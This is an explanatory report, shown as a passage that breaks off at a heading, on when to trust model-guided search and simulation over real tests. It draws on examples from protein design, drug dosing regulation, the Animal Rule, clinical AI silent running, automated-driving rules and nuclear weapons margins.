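Laboratory tests have shown these problems in real designs. In *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues (2023) trained models on versions of a small protein with one or two mutations, then used them to design versions with 5 to 50 mutations that should bind strongly to an antibody. Designs with 5 or 10 mutations often worked, but success fell sharply beyond that. The more complex models had predicted the effects of four mutations well but produced fewer strong binders than the simplest ones, so good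 validation results didn't identify the best model for the search.

*Catching virtual cheaters* (2024), a chemistry blog post about a paper from Brian Shoichet's group and others, describes tests of 128 very high-scoring molecules from a search of 1.7 billion. The target was an enzyme that helps bacteria resist antibiotics.

In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), Anthropic's AI agents designed small proteins to bind to 15 targets. In each campaign, the agents scored their candidates with structure-prediction models, improved the best ones, and submitted 30 designs per target. Two outside laboratories made and tested the proteins without knowing the agents' rankings.

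The true effect of a treatment rule is rarely known, so *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) uses a simulation. In it, refugees are assigned to cities, and no rule can raise employment above what random assignment achieves. The paper then applies a published method that learns a rule and estimates its benefit with a predictive model.

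| Search | What the model predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Protein with 5–10 mutations (Fahlberg and colleagues) | Strong binding | 5 of 5 designs chosen for close study beat the natural protein |
| Protein with 20 mutations (Fahlberg and colleagues) | Strong binding | 0 of 5 did |
| Molecules to block the enzyme (*Catching virtual cheaters*) | A very good fit for all 128 | 51 blocked it |
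| Proteins to bind 15 targets (Shanehsazzadeh) | The best candidates found for each target | 354 of 1,320 bound |
| Machine-learning settings (Ma and Zhao) | A score of 0.43 | A score of 0.34 |
| Refugee assignment (Bastani and colleagues) | About 60% higher employment | No gain |

The protein figures in the first two rows are a best case, because Fahlberg and colleagues chose these ten designs from those that had bound in an earlier screen.

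Searching against a model can still be very useful. Of the designs that the AI agents ranked first, 49% bound, compared with 27% of all their designs, so the ranking was informative. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) reports that a search of 1.7 billion molecules had twice the success rate of an earlier search of 99 million, although the earlier team had tested only 44 molecules. A success rate of 27% is excellent for deciding what to test, but 73% of the designs would have failed if used without testing.

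Using one score both to guide a search and to judge its results hides these failures. *Scaling Atomistic Protein Binder Design with Generative Pretraining and Test-Time Compute* (2026) uses the confidence of structure-prediction models to define a successful design, and notes that a search can also use such scores as its reward. These scores correlate with laboratory success, but a search that maximises them will raise the reported success rate even if it finds only designs that the predictor overrates.

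### Penalising uncertain designs

In conservative optimisation, modellers lower the scores of designs that are unlike the training data. *Steering Generative Models with Experimental Data for Protein Fitness Optimization* (2025) gives a simple example. Its scoring model had been tested only on proteins similar to the original, so the researchers cut a design's score by 1% for each mutation that took it below 60% sequence identity with the original. This penalty is easy to compute, but it may not match the model's real error.

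Disagreement between models is a better guide to uncertainty. Fahlberg and colleagues trained 100 networks that differed only in their random starting values. The networks' predictions were similar near the training data and diverged further away. The researchers ran one search for designs with a high median prediction and another for designs whose fifth-lowest prediction was high. Both approaches did about as well as the simplest models and better than single complex networks, which suggests that averaging mattered more than the second search's extra caution.

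A cautious search will miss good designs unlike those in the training data, and caution doesn't always prevent overrating. Ma and Zhao trained two models with the same conservative recipe, and one still exceeded its intended limit on overrating in 30% of searches among 100 candidates. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) notes that conservative methods perform poorly when data are scarce, as they often are in drug design.

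Some of the evidence for these methods also comes from other models. *Uncertainty Aware Quality-Diversity Optimization For Offline Biological Sequence Design* (2026) compares several search methods, including a conservative one, by scoring their designs with a model trained on a larger hidden dataset. This avoids the cost of laboratory work, but the scoring model can also be wrong about unusual designs.

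### A second model as judge

A second model can catch the first model's errors if it doesn't share them. In the enzyme study, researchers rescored the 128 molecules with a different method and flagged 39 as suspicious. None of the 39 worked, while 51 of the other 89 did, so dropping the flagged molecules would have raised the success rate from 40% to 57%. A much slower method caught 37 of the 39, and another caught at most 24 while rejecting nine molecules that worked. In earlier data on nine other targets, the first rescoring method would have rejected one potent molecule for each of three targets.

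A second model helps more when its errors are more independent of the first's. If two models have errors of the same typical size and a correlation of *r*, the second will on average repeat a fraction *r* of the first one's error on the selected candidate. Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, measured such correlations for programs that predict how a molecule sits in a protein. The correlation was 0.72 between AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1, which were both trained on the public archive of protein structures, and 0.45 between AlphaFold 3 and a physics-based docking program.

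The 1,000 schedules all control 70% of tumours, but the first simulator predicts 83% for the winner. If these figures apply, a second simulator whose errors have a correlation of 0.72 with the first's would predict about 79%, which looks like confirmation. With a correlation of 0.45 it would predict 76%, and with independent errors 70%.

Models that share training data don't always make the same errors. The errors of Boltz-2, another learned model, had a correlation of only 0.52 with those of AlphaFold 3. A company therefore has to measure the correlation by comparing both models' predictions with real results, preferably for designs like the selected one.

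Learning a rule from a model trained on half of a dataset and testing it in a model trained on the other half can still overstate the rule's benefit. Bastani and colleagues show that both models can have the same systematic error, because the training method pulls predictions in the same direction wherever data are sparse. A rule that scores well because of the first model's error then scores well in the second for the same reason. The researchers also found that 53 of 55 papers in one management journal had relied on a model to estimate the benefit of a learned rule.

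An independent model used to check designs also has to be accurate. Kim and colleagues tested whether AlphaFold 3's confidence could separate molecules that bind from those that don't, using molecules that had been tested after docking searches. For one brain receptor, its AUC was 0.46, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, while the docking score reached about 0.71. The comparison favours docking because docking had helped to choose the molecules. Requiring several models to agree can also discard designs that work, since *ProtDBench* (2026) found limited consensus among structure predictors on which designs to keep.

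### Testing the selected design

A new test of the winning design avoids both problems, because the search could not have exploited errors in a test that hadn't happened yet. Ma and Zhao recommend letting models propose anything, while basing every conclusion on real results. In one of their tasks, a search guided by a good model reached its target after 94 real evaluations, compared with 204 for random search. A badly biased model wasted evaluations but could not make a poor candidate pass.

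One proposal is to test the whole selection process repeatedly, so that a company can trust the model's future choices without testing each one. The company draws a set of candidates, picks the one that scores best in the model, tests it, and starts again with a new set. If it tests about 300 candidates chosen this way and none fails, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. The company has to repeat the check if it retrains the model or searches a different kind of candidate.

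A laboratory can test 300 proteins, and an engineer might be able to test 300 cheap bench samples, but nobody can run 300 trials of dosing schedules. The company wanted to avoid a trial of the cancer drug's chosen schedule, but that trial is the only direct test of whether the schedule controls tumours.

The test also loses its value if the company keeps testing schedules until one passes. If each useless schedule has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 51% chance that at least one of 14 will pass.

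### Limiting the search

A company can instead search only where it has good data. The FDA's limits for PD-1 and PD-L1 antibodies would work this way. If the company applied them to the cancer drug and increased the dose in proportion to the gap between doses, the search would stop at about four and a half weeks, because the low point may fall by no more than 20%. Patients' trips to hospital would be cut by a third instead of a half, and the company might miss an excellent six-week schedule. The model would still somewhat overrate the best schedule within the limits, though probably by less.

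*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes looking for a treatment rule whose benefit the data can confirm, even if another rule has a higher predicted benefit. *WingBench* (2026), a test of how AI agents search for better wing designs, includes standard search programs that follow a similar principle. Once at least one design has passed evaluation, these programs recommend the best of the evaluated designs, never an untried one.

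Lyu and colleagues suggest spreading the tests across the top million molecules instead of testing only the top 100. In their simulations of very large libraries, this cut the share of false winners from 100% to 25–50%. It works when thousands of candidates are about equally promising and a company can test many of them, but it doesn't help a company that must choose a single schedule.

### Would a regulator know about the search?

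A reviewer who sees only the winning schedule's score of 86% can't tell how much to shrink it. The full list of scores would help more than the number of candidates. If the scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and validation shows that the model's errors have one of 4, the true rates must have a standard deviation of about 3, which gives the correction of 0.36. If the scores have a standard deviation of only 4 points, the errors could account for all of the variation, and the winner may be no better than the rest.

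None of the FDA documents discussed earlier appears to call explicitly for this information, though M15 comes closest. If a company used a simulator both to choose the six-week schedule and to provide evidence for it, mentioning only the second use would describe the context of use incompletely. The analysis plan that M15 recommends should also cover the search, since a search is a method. But a company could search a million schedules first and then write an accurate plan to simulate only the winner, and the reviewer might never learn about the search.

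The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI covers how sponsors choose between versions of a model, but not how a model selects a treatment. Because the draft excludes drug discovery, a company might also argue that its search was exempt. That argument would be weak if only the simulator supported the chosen schedule, because the search affects how strong the simulator's score is as evidence.

Because the device guidance covers applicability, reviewers can ask for tests close to the design that the search selected. These tests address the problem of unfamiliar designs, but they don't show how many candidates the company compared.

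Adding a few entries to M15's assessment table would close most of this gap. The company would state whether the same model, or one trained on the same data, had chosen the proposal, describe how it generated the candidates, and provide all their scores and the results of any failed tests. Computers can record most of this automatically, so it would take little extra work. Shanehsazzadeh has already done part of this by publishing the result for every design with reliable measurements, including the failures, and by having the agents record their decisions. But a company could leave an earlier search out of its records, so when a decision depends heavily on the model, a new test of the selected design is stronger protection than disclosure.

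## When is acting on a model better than waiting for a test?

Acting on a model is better than waiting for a test when the drawbacks of waiting outweigh the value of the result. A result has value only if it could change the decision, so its value depends on how likely the model is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, and how accurate the test is.

### What a perfect test is worth

Suppose a model gives a new treatment an 80% chance of working. Patients as a group gain 10 units of health if it works and lose 20 if it doesn't. The expected value of using it now is

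0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

If doctors ran a perfect test first, they would use the treatment only if it worked, which has an expected value of 0.8 × 10, or 8. The test therefore adds 4, a gain economists call the value of information. It is worth running if the delay does less harm than that.

The loss from delay depends on how long the test takes. Suppose the gain or harm builds up evenly over ten years, after which something better replaces the treatment. A working treatment adds 1 unit a year, and a harmful one subtracts 2. If a perfect test takes *t* years, testing first is worth 0.8 × (10 − *t*). This is more than 4, the value of acting immediately, if the test takes less than five years.

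The balance shifts with the probability and with how much of the harm doctors can reverse:

| Chance of working | Loss if it fails | Use it now | Perfect test first, before the cost of delay | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 95% | 20 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1 |
| 60% | 20 | −2 | 6 | 6 |
| 80% | 5 (doctors can reverse most of the harm) | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| 80% | 60 (permanent injury) | −4 | 8 | 8 |

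In the third and fifth rows, using the treatment now would do more harm than good on average. Without a test, the best choice is not to use it, which is worth 0.

### Fast tests and accurate tests

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the treatment works. Using the treatment only if it passes is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 20, or 6.8, so the test adds 2.8 instead of the 4 that a perfect test would add. A test that is right 80% of the time adds 1.6. One that is right two-thirds of the time adds nothing, because a treatment that failed it would still have a two-in-three chance of working, which is the break-even point.

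A quick, less accurate test can be better than a slow, perfect one. On the ten-year timetable, a perfect test that takes four years gives 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, while a one-year test that is right 80% of the time gives about 5.0.

Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022) developed this kind of calculation for tests of toxic chemicals in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs*. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP* then used the approach to compare a five-day animal study, which measures changes in gene activity, with a traditional assessment based on a two-year rodent study. The five-day study was the better choice in most scenarios, despite its presumed greater uncertainty, because the agency could act on the result years earlier.

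The EPA was evaluating its own method, and the quicker method still uses animals, so the case doesn't show that a simulation would be good enough. Delay is also unusually harmful here because people may already be taking in the chemical while the agency waits, whereas patients waiting for a new drug usually get the existing treatment.

Regulators don't always decide by expected value. Hagiwara and colleagues also model a decision-maker who won't act until the 90% range for a risk is entirely above or below a target. The FDA is closer to this rule when it approves drugs, because the law requires substantial evidence that they work. A company could not win approval by showing that its drug had a positive expected value, but calculating that value could help it choose which test to run.

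### When the model is overconfident

All these figures depend on the 80% being right. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) proves that a model's estimate of a decision's value is correct on average if the model is calibrated, meaning that treatments it gives an 80% chance of succeeding work 80% of the time.

Suppose only 60% of them work, and the delay does 5 units of harm. A company that believes the model's 80% figure will skip the test, since it expects 4 from acting now and only 8 − 5 = 3 from testing first. But acting now is actually worth −2 and testing first is worth 6 − 5 = 1, so the model's overestimate leaves patients 3 units worse off.

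AI systems can be overconfident by this much or more. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) asked AI agents to build models that forecast financial returns, then to estimate the chance that each model would beat a simple historical average. When agents running on three commercial language models gave a positive verdict on simulated data, their estimates averaged 59% to 69%, but the forecasts beat the historical average in 35% to 48% of those cases.

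Letting a system choose its own projects can make this worse, as the earlier calculations on search suggest. In August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 mathematical conjectures and gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving each. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports a main success rate of 9 out of 87.

But *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found the opposite error, underconfidence, in leading models' judgments of scientific evidence. The models were better than chance at telling strong evidence from weak, but their probabilities were so poorly calibrated that answering 50% every time would have scored better. Further training improved this considerably.

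Underconfidence can also lead to a worse decision. If treatments that a model gives a 60% chance of working really work 80% of the time, and delay again reduces the payoff by 5, the company will test first and get 3 on average, when it could have got 4 by acting without a test.

A company can correct its model's probabilities by comparing past predictions with what happened, but this takes a long record. If the model gave each of 20 treatments an 80% chance of working and 12 worked, the true success rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%, so the company couldn't tell whether the model was badly overconfident or about right. The record also has to come from similar proposals, because accurate predictions about new dosing schedules are little evidence that the model will be accurate about new molecules.

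### When nobody can run the human trial

Some drugs can't be tested in people, however long we wait, because the trial would be unethical. Researchers can't give volunteers smallpox or nerve gas to see whether a drug saves them, and attacks and accidents are too rare to study. Since 2002, the FDA's Animal Rule has allowed it to approve drugs for such cases based on animal studies. The rule is the closest precedent for approving a drug without evidence from patients that it works, although it concerns animal studies rather than computer simulations.

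FDA's *Animal Rule Information* describes a narrow scope. The drug must treat or prevent a serious condition caused by a lethal or permanently disabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear substance. Human studies of effectiveness must be both unethical and infeasible, and no other route to approval may be available. The company still has to show in people that the drug is safe. The evidence of effectiveness must meet four conditions:

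- Scientists understand reasonably well how the substance does its damage and how the drug prevents it.
- The drug works in more than one species expected to respond as humans do, or in one very well-studied species.
- The studies measure something clearly related to the benefit people want, usually survival.
- Data on how the drug behaves in animals and humans let the company choose an effective human dose.

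These conditions resemble those that successful simulations have met, such as a known mechanism and an outcome that matters to patients. Approval also requires the company to study the drug in patients if that becomes feasible and ethical, accept restrictions on its use if they are needed for safety, and tell patients that the evidence of effectiveness came from animals alone.

The FDA lists 19 approvals from 2003 to 2024, counting separate forms of the same drug. Five are for anthrax, four for radiation sickness, three each for plague and smallpox, two for the nerve agent soman, and one each for cyanide and botulism.

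If an AI system proposed a new cancer treatment schedule, acting on a model instead of waiting for a trial would not be justified, because a trial would be ethical and feasible, though slow and expensive.

#### Two drugs that later faced human trials

Tecovirimat is the clearest example of the risk of acting on a model. The FDA approved it for smallpox in 2018, and European regulators also approved it for mpox, a related and usually milder disease. In the key monkey experiments, every untreated animal died, while 83% survived if treatment began four days after infection and 50% survived if it began six days after.

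Mpox outbreaks then made human trials possible. According to *Mpox in Europe, 2022–2026*, one trial enrolled 597 patients in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where a more severe type of the virus circulates, and another enrolled 480 in Argentina, Brazil and Switzerland. Neither trial found a benefit, and two others didn't either. In one of those other two, which had 412 participants, 83% of people on the drug and 84% on placebo had recovered by day 29. CIDRAP's *Tpoxx doesn’t improve on placebo in achieving key mpox outcomes* quotes Joseph Eron, one of the investigators, as saying that scientists had "widely expected" the drug to work.

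In March 2026, the EMA recommended ending tecovirimat's use for mpox. The EMA's *Tecovirimat SIGA* states that the European Commission has made its final decision. The agency kept the approval for smallpox, for which animal and laboratory data are still the best available evidence.

That is defensible because the trials differed from the monkey experiments in two important ways. Patients began treatment an average of six to nine days after symptoms started, and even longer after infection. The trials also measured how fast skin lesions healed, whereas the monkey studies measured survival. Too few patients died in the Congolese trial to show whether the drug saves lives. The monkeys had the same virus as the patients but a much deadlier disease, so the experiments were a poor match for ordinary mpox. They may still be a good match for smallpox, although there is no way to check this.

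Ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic that the FDA approved for plague under the same rule in 2015, has done better. *Ciprofloxacin versus Aminoglycoside-Ciprofloxacin for Bubonic Plague* (2025) describes a randomised trial in Madagascar. Treatment failed in 9.0% of 111 patients on ciprofloxacin alone and in 8.1% of 111 who received an injected antibiotic for three days before switching to ciprofloxacin. Since both groups took ciprofloxacin, the trial couldn't measure how much better it is than no treatment. But untreated bubonic plague often kills 30–60% of patients, so failure rates this low suggest that the drug works. Ciprofloxacin was also an easier case, because doctors already knew how it behaved in people with other bacterial infections.

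### Between a simulation and a full trial

Most AI proposals fall between these extremes. A full trial is possible, but a company or hospital can first take smaller steps, each of which removes a different uncertainty:

| Step | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Run the AI silently beside normal care | Whether it works on live data and predicts accurately under current treatment | What would happen if doctors followed its advice |
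| Treat a few patients first | Drug levels, and common side effects that appear quickly | Rare or slow harm, and modest differences in benefit |
| Show the advice to some doctors | Whether they understand it, ignore it or trust it too much | Whether patients do better |
| Approve on condition of later data | Whether a promising early result leads to a lasting benefit | Nothing, if the later trial is good, but patients bear the risk until it ends |

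#### Silent running

In silent running, also called shadow mode, an AI system produces recommendations that the treating doctors don't see. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an evaluation in Britain's National Health Service in which an AI system's findings were hidden from radiologists and reviewed afterwards. The system could not influence anyone's care, so it could not cause harm.

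Silent running works well for diagnosis. A patient either has lung cancer or doesn't, whatever the software reports, so researchers can count its mistakes. It works less well for treatment. If the AI recommends a high dose and the doctor gives a low one, researchers learn only what happened on the low dose, which is the same problem they face with past records. For the cancer drug, silent running could show whether the simulator's predictions hold for new patients on the three-week schedule, but it couldn't test the predictions for six weeks between doses because no patient would be treated that way.

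Silent running can expose practical failures that tests on old records miss. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, recommends checking how often data are missing, how quickly predictions arrive, and how often patients differ from those the system was trained on. It places silent running third of six stages, after tests on data from other hospitals and periods, and before early use by doctors, a randomised trial and long-term surveillance. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that no formal guidance exists on silent running.

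#### Treating a few patients first

Starting with a small group limits how many people are hurt when a harm is common and appears quickly. The antibody TGN1412 harmed all six of its first volunteers within hours, so treating one person and waiting a day would have spared the other five.

The same precaution gives little protection against rare harms, as the earlier calculations for small trials showed, or against harms that take longer to appear than the researchers wait. Its value therefore depends on knowing roughly how soon harm would appear. For the six-week cancer schedule, one full cycle would show the drug's new highest and lowest levels in the blood, but a tumour might take months to grow visibly.

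#### Approving now and testing later

A regulator can also approve a treatment on early evidence and require more data afterwards, as the FDA did with pembrolizumab's six-week schedule. Suppose a perfect trial of the treatment in the first example takes three years. On the ten-year timetable, the choices are worth:

- waiting for the trial: 0.8 × 7 = 5.6
- approving now and withdrawing the treatment if the trial fails: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 6.8
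- approving now and never finishing the trial: 4

Conditional approval is best if the company finishes the trial, because a harmful treatment then does damage for three years instead of ten. But the company has less reason to finish once it can sell the treatment, and patients may refuse to be randomised when they can get it from their own doctor. On these figures, approving now is better than waiting only if the trial has at least a 57% chance of being completed.

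Vervaart, Strong and colleagues (2021) similarly warn, in *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information*, that when a health authority must decide while a trial is still running, adopting the treatment can be hard to reverse and may remove the manufacturer's incentive to supply more data. Their examples use 12 months of survival data to compare treatments over 20 years, so most of the predicted benefit comes from extending the survival curves beyond the data. Longer follow-up is valuable partly because it shows which extended curve is right.

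### The FDA's pilot on early trials

Another option is to make the trials faster, so that less is lost by waiting. In April 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a proposed pilot in which companies running early trials would use AI for tasks such as recruiting patients, choosing doses, watching for side effects and deciding whether to move from Phase 1 to Phase 2 (*AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program*, 2026). The agency would apply the ideas in its 2025 AI draft. According to Akin Gump's *FDA makes moves to modernize drug development clinical trial paradigm*, the FDA also announced two trials that report results and warning signs to the agency as they happen, to shorten the gaps between phases.

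The pilot would help companies run trials rather than replace them, so it carries less risk than most of the proposals discussed here. The main difficulty is telling whether the AI improves decisions. The notice asks how to measure agreement between AI-supported and traditional decisions, but agreement doesn't show that either is right, and an AI system that always agreed with traditional decisions would only make them faster.

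The notice also mentions a better measure, which is whether fewer drugs fail in late trials. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in Phase 3 success from 30% to 40%, the FDA would need to follow for years about 350 drugs chosen with AI and 350 chosen without it. A pilot is unlikely to be that large. It could more realistically record each AI recommendation before the result is known and check cases where the AI and the company's experts disagreed.

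The FDA (2026) extended the 29 May deadline for comments. In RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*, companies and academics ask the agency to explain its aims and set specific measures and goals.

### Monitoring after the decision

A regulator that acts on a model can keep monitoring both the model and the patients. The FDA's AI draft deals mainly with the model. It calls for "life cycle maintenance", which means checking whether a model still performs well enough for its context of use. The company should decide in advance what to measure, how often, and which results would trigger a new test. If the model changes substantially, the company may have to repeat parts of the original credibility assessment.

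The draft's main example is manufacturing, where a model may run for years while materials and equipment change. A company can agree on a change plan with the FDA beforehand, including which changes it can make without asking again. For the camera system that checks how full vials are, the plan might let the manufacturer retrain the model on new images as long as the retrained model still catches 99% of underfilled vials in a separate test.

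Such checks matter much less for a simulator that a company uses once to justify a dosing schedule. By the time patients receive the schedule, the simulator is no longer in use, and the regulator needs to monitor the patients instead.

Withdrawal triggers work best when the regulator sets them before approval, when neither the company nor its patients depend on the treatment yet. Suppose the six-week schedule is expected to control 80% of tumours, and the regulator will suspend it if doctors report control in fewer than 150 of the first 200 patients. If the true rate is 80%, the chance of suspension is under 4%. If the true rate is only 70%, the chance is 93%. But the regulator could suspend a good schedule if the first patients are sicker than those in the old trial, so a randomised comparison group would make the trigger more reliable.

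#### Harm that appears after years

Monitoring can limit harm only if the harm appears before many people have had the treatment. Suppose 10,000 patients start a treatment each year and it seriously injures one in 100 of them. Even if the regulator stops it on the day the first injuries appear, the toll depends on the delay:

| Injuries appear after | Patients already treated | Patients who will be injured |
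|---|---|---|
| One month | About 830 | 8 |
| One year | 10,000 | 100 |
| Five years | 50,000 | 500 |
| Ten years | 100,000 | 1,000 |

Conditional approval has the same weakness. If a three-year trial ends before the injuries begin, its results will support the approval of a harmful treatment. Waiting for that trial before approving the treatment wouldn't reveal the harm either. Only a longer trial would. If it followed 1,000 treated people for five years, about 10 would be injured, compared with 500 people if the treatment were approved first.

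Regulators may also fail to recognise the first cases of harm. If 2% of patients would develop heart failure without the treatment and 3% would develop it with the treatment, no individual case looks suspicious. Detecting the increase with 80% probability would take about 3,800 patients in each of two comparable groups.

A regulator can reduce the harm by limiting how many patients start the treatment in its early years. With 1,000 a year instead of 10,000, an injury that takes five years to appear would affect 50 people instead of 500. But if the treatment turns out to be safe and effective, 9,000 patients a year will have gone without it.

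## Do these standards work outside medicine?

The medical standards only partly work in other fields. Anyone can state what a model is for and ask for more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. But many fields lack an independent reviewer who can refuse a proposal, or past trials to test a model against.

The three fields below have different reasons for using simulation. Testing self-driving cars on the road puts people at risk, the United States has stopped full nuclear tests, and the effects of a public policy can take years to appear.

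| | Automated driving | Nuclear weapons maintenance | Policy tested on simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of a question of interest | Will the car stop for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van at night? | Will an old warhead still work after engineers replace some of its parts? | Will a plainer letter persuade more people to pay their tax on time? |
| Context of use | Simulation covers situations too rare or dangerous for track and road tests | Simulation links experiments on components to the performance of the whole weapon | A language model answers as different kinds of people would |
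| Model influence | Medium to high | High | Low if a pilot follows, high if not |
| Decision consequence | High | Very high | Low for a letter, high for a cut in benefits |
| Available validation | Track and road tests, with few examples of the rarest dangers | Over 1,000 old tests, but none of the weapons in their present condition | Past surveys and experiments, some of which the model may have memorised |
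| Who can refuse | An approval authority in some countries | The government that owns the weapons | Usually nobody outside the body proposing the policy |

### Automated driving

Road tests alone can't show that a self-driving car is safe enough, because fatal crashes are rare. Suppose human drivers cause one death every 100 million kilometres. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them about 300 million kilometres without a death. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) adds that a change to the software can require new evidence.

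#### The UN rules

In June 2026 the UN forum that sets vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two versions. One, under a 1958 treaty, binds the countries that apply it, which are likely to include the EU's members and Japan. The other, under a 1998 treaty, gives countries such as the United States and China a template for their own laws.

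The binding version is not yet in force. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the treaty's members have six months to object, and the rules will be blocked if more than a fifth of them do. The treaty has 62 members, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so blocking the rules would take 13 objections. The members who voted in June were unanimous, so the rules will probably take effect at the end of January 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes the accompanying guidance as a draft that experts planned to refine for a meeting in September.

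To win approval for a self-driving car, a manufacturer has to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the car drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. Regulators expect evidence from simulation, track tests and road tests, and the manufacturer has to show that all three are credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This approach is more even-handed than medicine's treatment of animal tests.

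The rules don't appear to limit how much of a safety case can rest on simulation. Distance driven is a poor measure of the model's influence on that case. By 2021 the robotaxi company Waymo had reported about 20 billion simulated miles, 1,000 times its 20 million on public roads. But if a simulator is wrong about how tyres grip wet roads, another billion miles in it won't reveal the error. A better measure would be how many of the safety claims have no other support.

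#### Judging a simulation toolchain

According to Elliot London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, an article for the simulation company rFpro, the draft rules called for manufacturers to document their toolchain, the linked programs that simulate the road, the traffic, the sensors and the car. The documentation was to include the toolchain's scope, assumptions, numerical errors and sources of uncertainty, and to explain any mismatch with real tests. The draft set no minimum level of realism, but it called for quality in proportion to the risk.

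The UN's existing rules for driver-assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, include a more detailed method. Like the ASME standard, it rates a simulation by its influence on a decision and the consequences of that decision. The rating determines whether the simulation needs a full credibility assessment, needs one only if the assessor asks, or needs none. The assessment includes verification, sensitivity analysis and validation.

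Two of the method's recommendations go beyond most of the medical documents. The manufacturer should show that the people who validate and run the simulation are competent, and should add a safety margin that reflects the uncertainty in the results. For example, if the simulated stopping distance could be 2 metres too short, a car that stops 1.5 metres from a pedestrian in the simulation should not pass.

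The assessor can audit the documents, test the whole toolchain and ask the manufacturer to repeat tests that don't match. But most of these principles for using simulation are recommendations rather than requirements.

#### Simulated and real results

In 2020 Daniel Fremont, Edward Kim and colleagues simulated a self-driving car meeting a pedestrian, then repeated some of the tests with a real car on a track in California. About 93% of the tests that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track, but only about 62% of the unsafe ones were unsafe there. The simulator was therefore useful for finding situations worth testing, but it missed some unsafe ones, and the number of track tests was small.

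A false alarm wastes engineers' time, while false confidence can put a dangerous car on the road. An overall agreement rate counts both errors equally. Suppose a car would fail 20 of 1,000 scenarios in reality, and a simulator catches 8 of these failures, misses 12 and raises 18 false alarms. It agrees with reality 97% of the time. A simulator that passed every scenario would agree 98% of the time and catch none of the failures. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues therefore call for tests that report all four combinations of simulated and real passes and failures.

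One review covers 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving. Most try to reduce the gap, but more realistic simulated images may not change how the car drives. A small timing error, however, can turn a pass into a failure if the car only just brakes in time. Only 61 of the studies used more than one of four kinds of measure: sensors, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes.

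*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares matching tests of a small model car run in four ways: entirely in simulation, with a real car receiving simulated sensor data, with virtual obstacles added to real sensor data, and entirely in reality. Pure simulation underestimated how much the car's behaviour varied. Using a real car made the movements more realistic, but errors in the sensor data appeared to affect its driving more than errors in how it moved. Adding virtual obstacles to real sensor data came closest to reality.

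This result from a model car in an indoor room is weak evidence about full-sized cars in traffic, but it is a reason for caution about tests that skip the sensors. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues note that Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings, allows its virtual tests to assume perfect perception within a specified procedure. Such a test can show that a car brakes correctly for a pedestrian it has detected, but it can't show that the car will detect the pedestrian.

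### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The United States stopped full nuclear tests in 1992, after more than 1,000 of them, but it still needs to know whether its ageing warheads would work. Engineers at three national laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, take weapons apart to look for damage. They also set off the ordinary explosives around a substitute core and take X-ray images as it collapses. In underground experiments in Nevada, they compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The laboratories combine these results in computer models, which they have checked against the old tests, to predict how the whole weapon would perform.

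#### Margins and uncertainties

The laboratories then compare each important prediction with the minimum the weapon needs. They call this method quantification of margins and uncertainties. With *M* for the margin above the minimum and *U* for the uncertainty,

confidence ratio = *M* / *U*

In a modern warhead, a first nuclear stage has to release enough energy to set off a second. Suppose the first stage must release at least 5 units, the models predict 8, and the uncertainty is 1.5. The margin is 3, and the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2. If ageing reduces the predicted energy to 7, the ratio falls to 1.3.

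Engineers can raise the ratio by reducing the uncertainty with better models and experiments, or by increasing the margin. For example, they can replace the weapon's tritium more often, because this gas boosts the first stage but decays over time. A larger margin makes the decision less sensitive to errors in the model. Drug companies do something similar when they keep a new dosing schedule close to one that has already worked.

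#### Criticisms of the method

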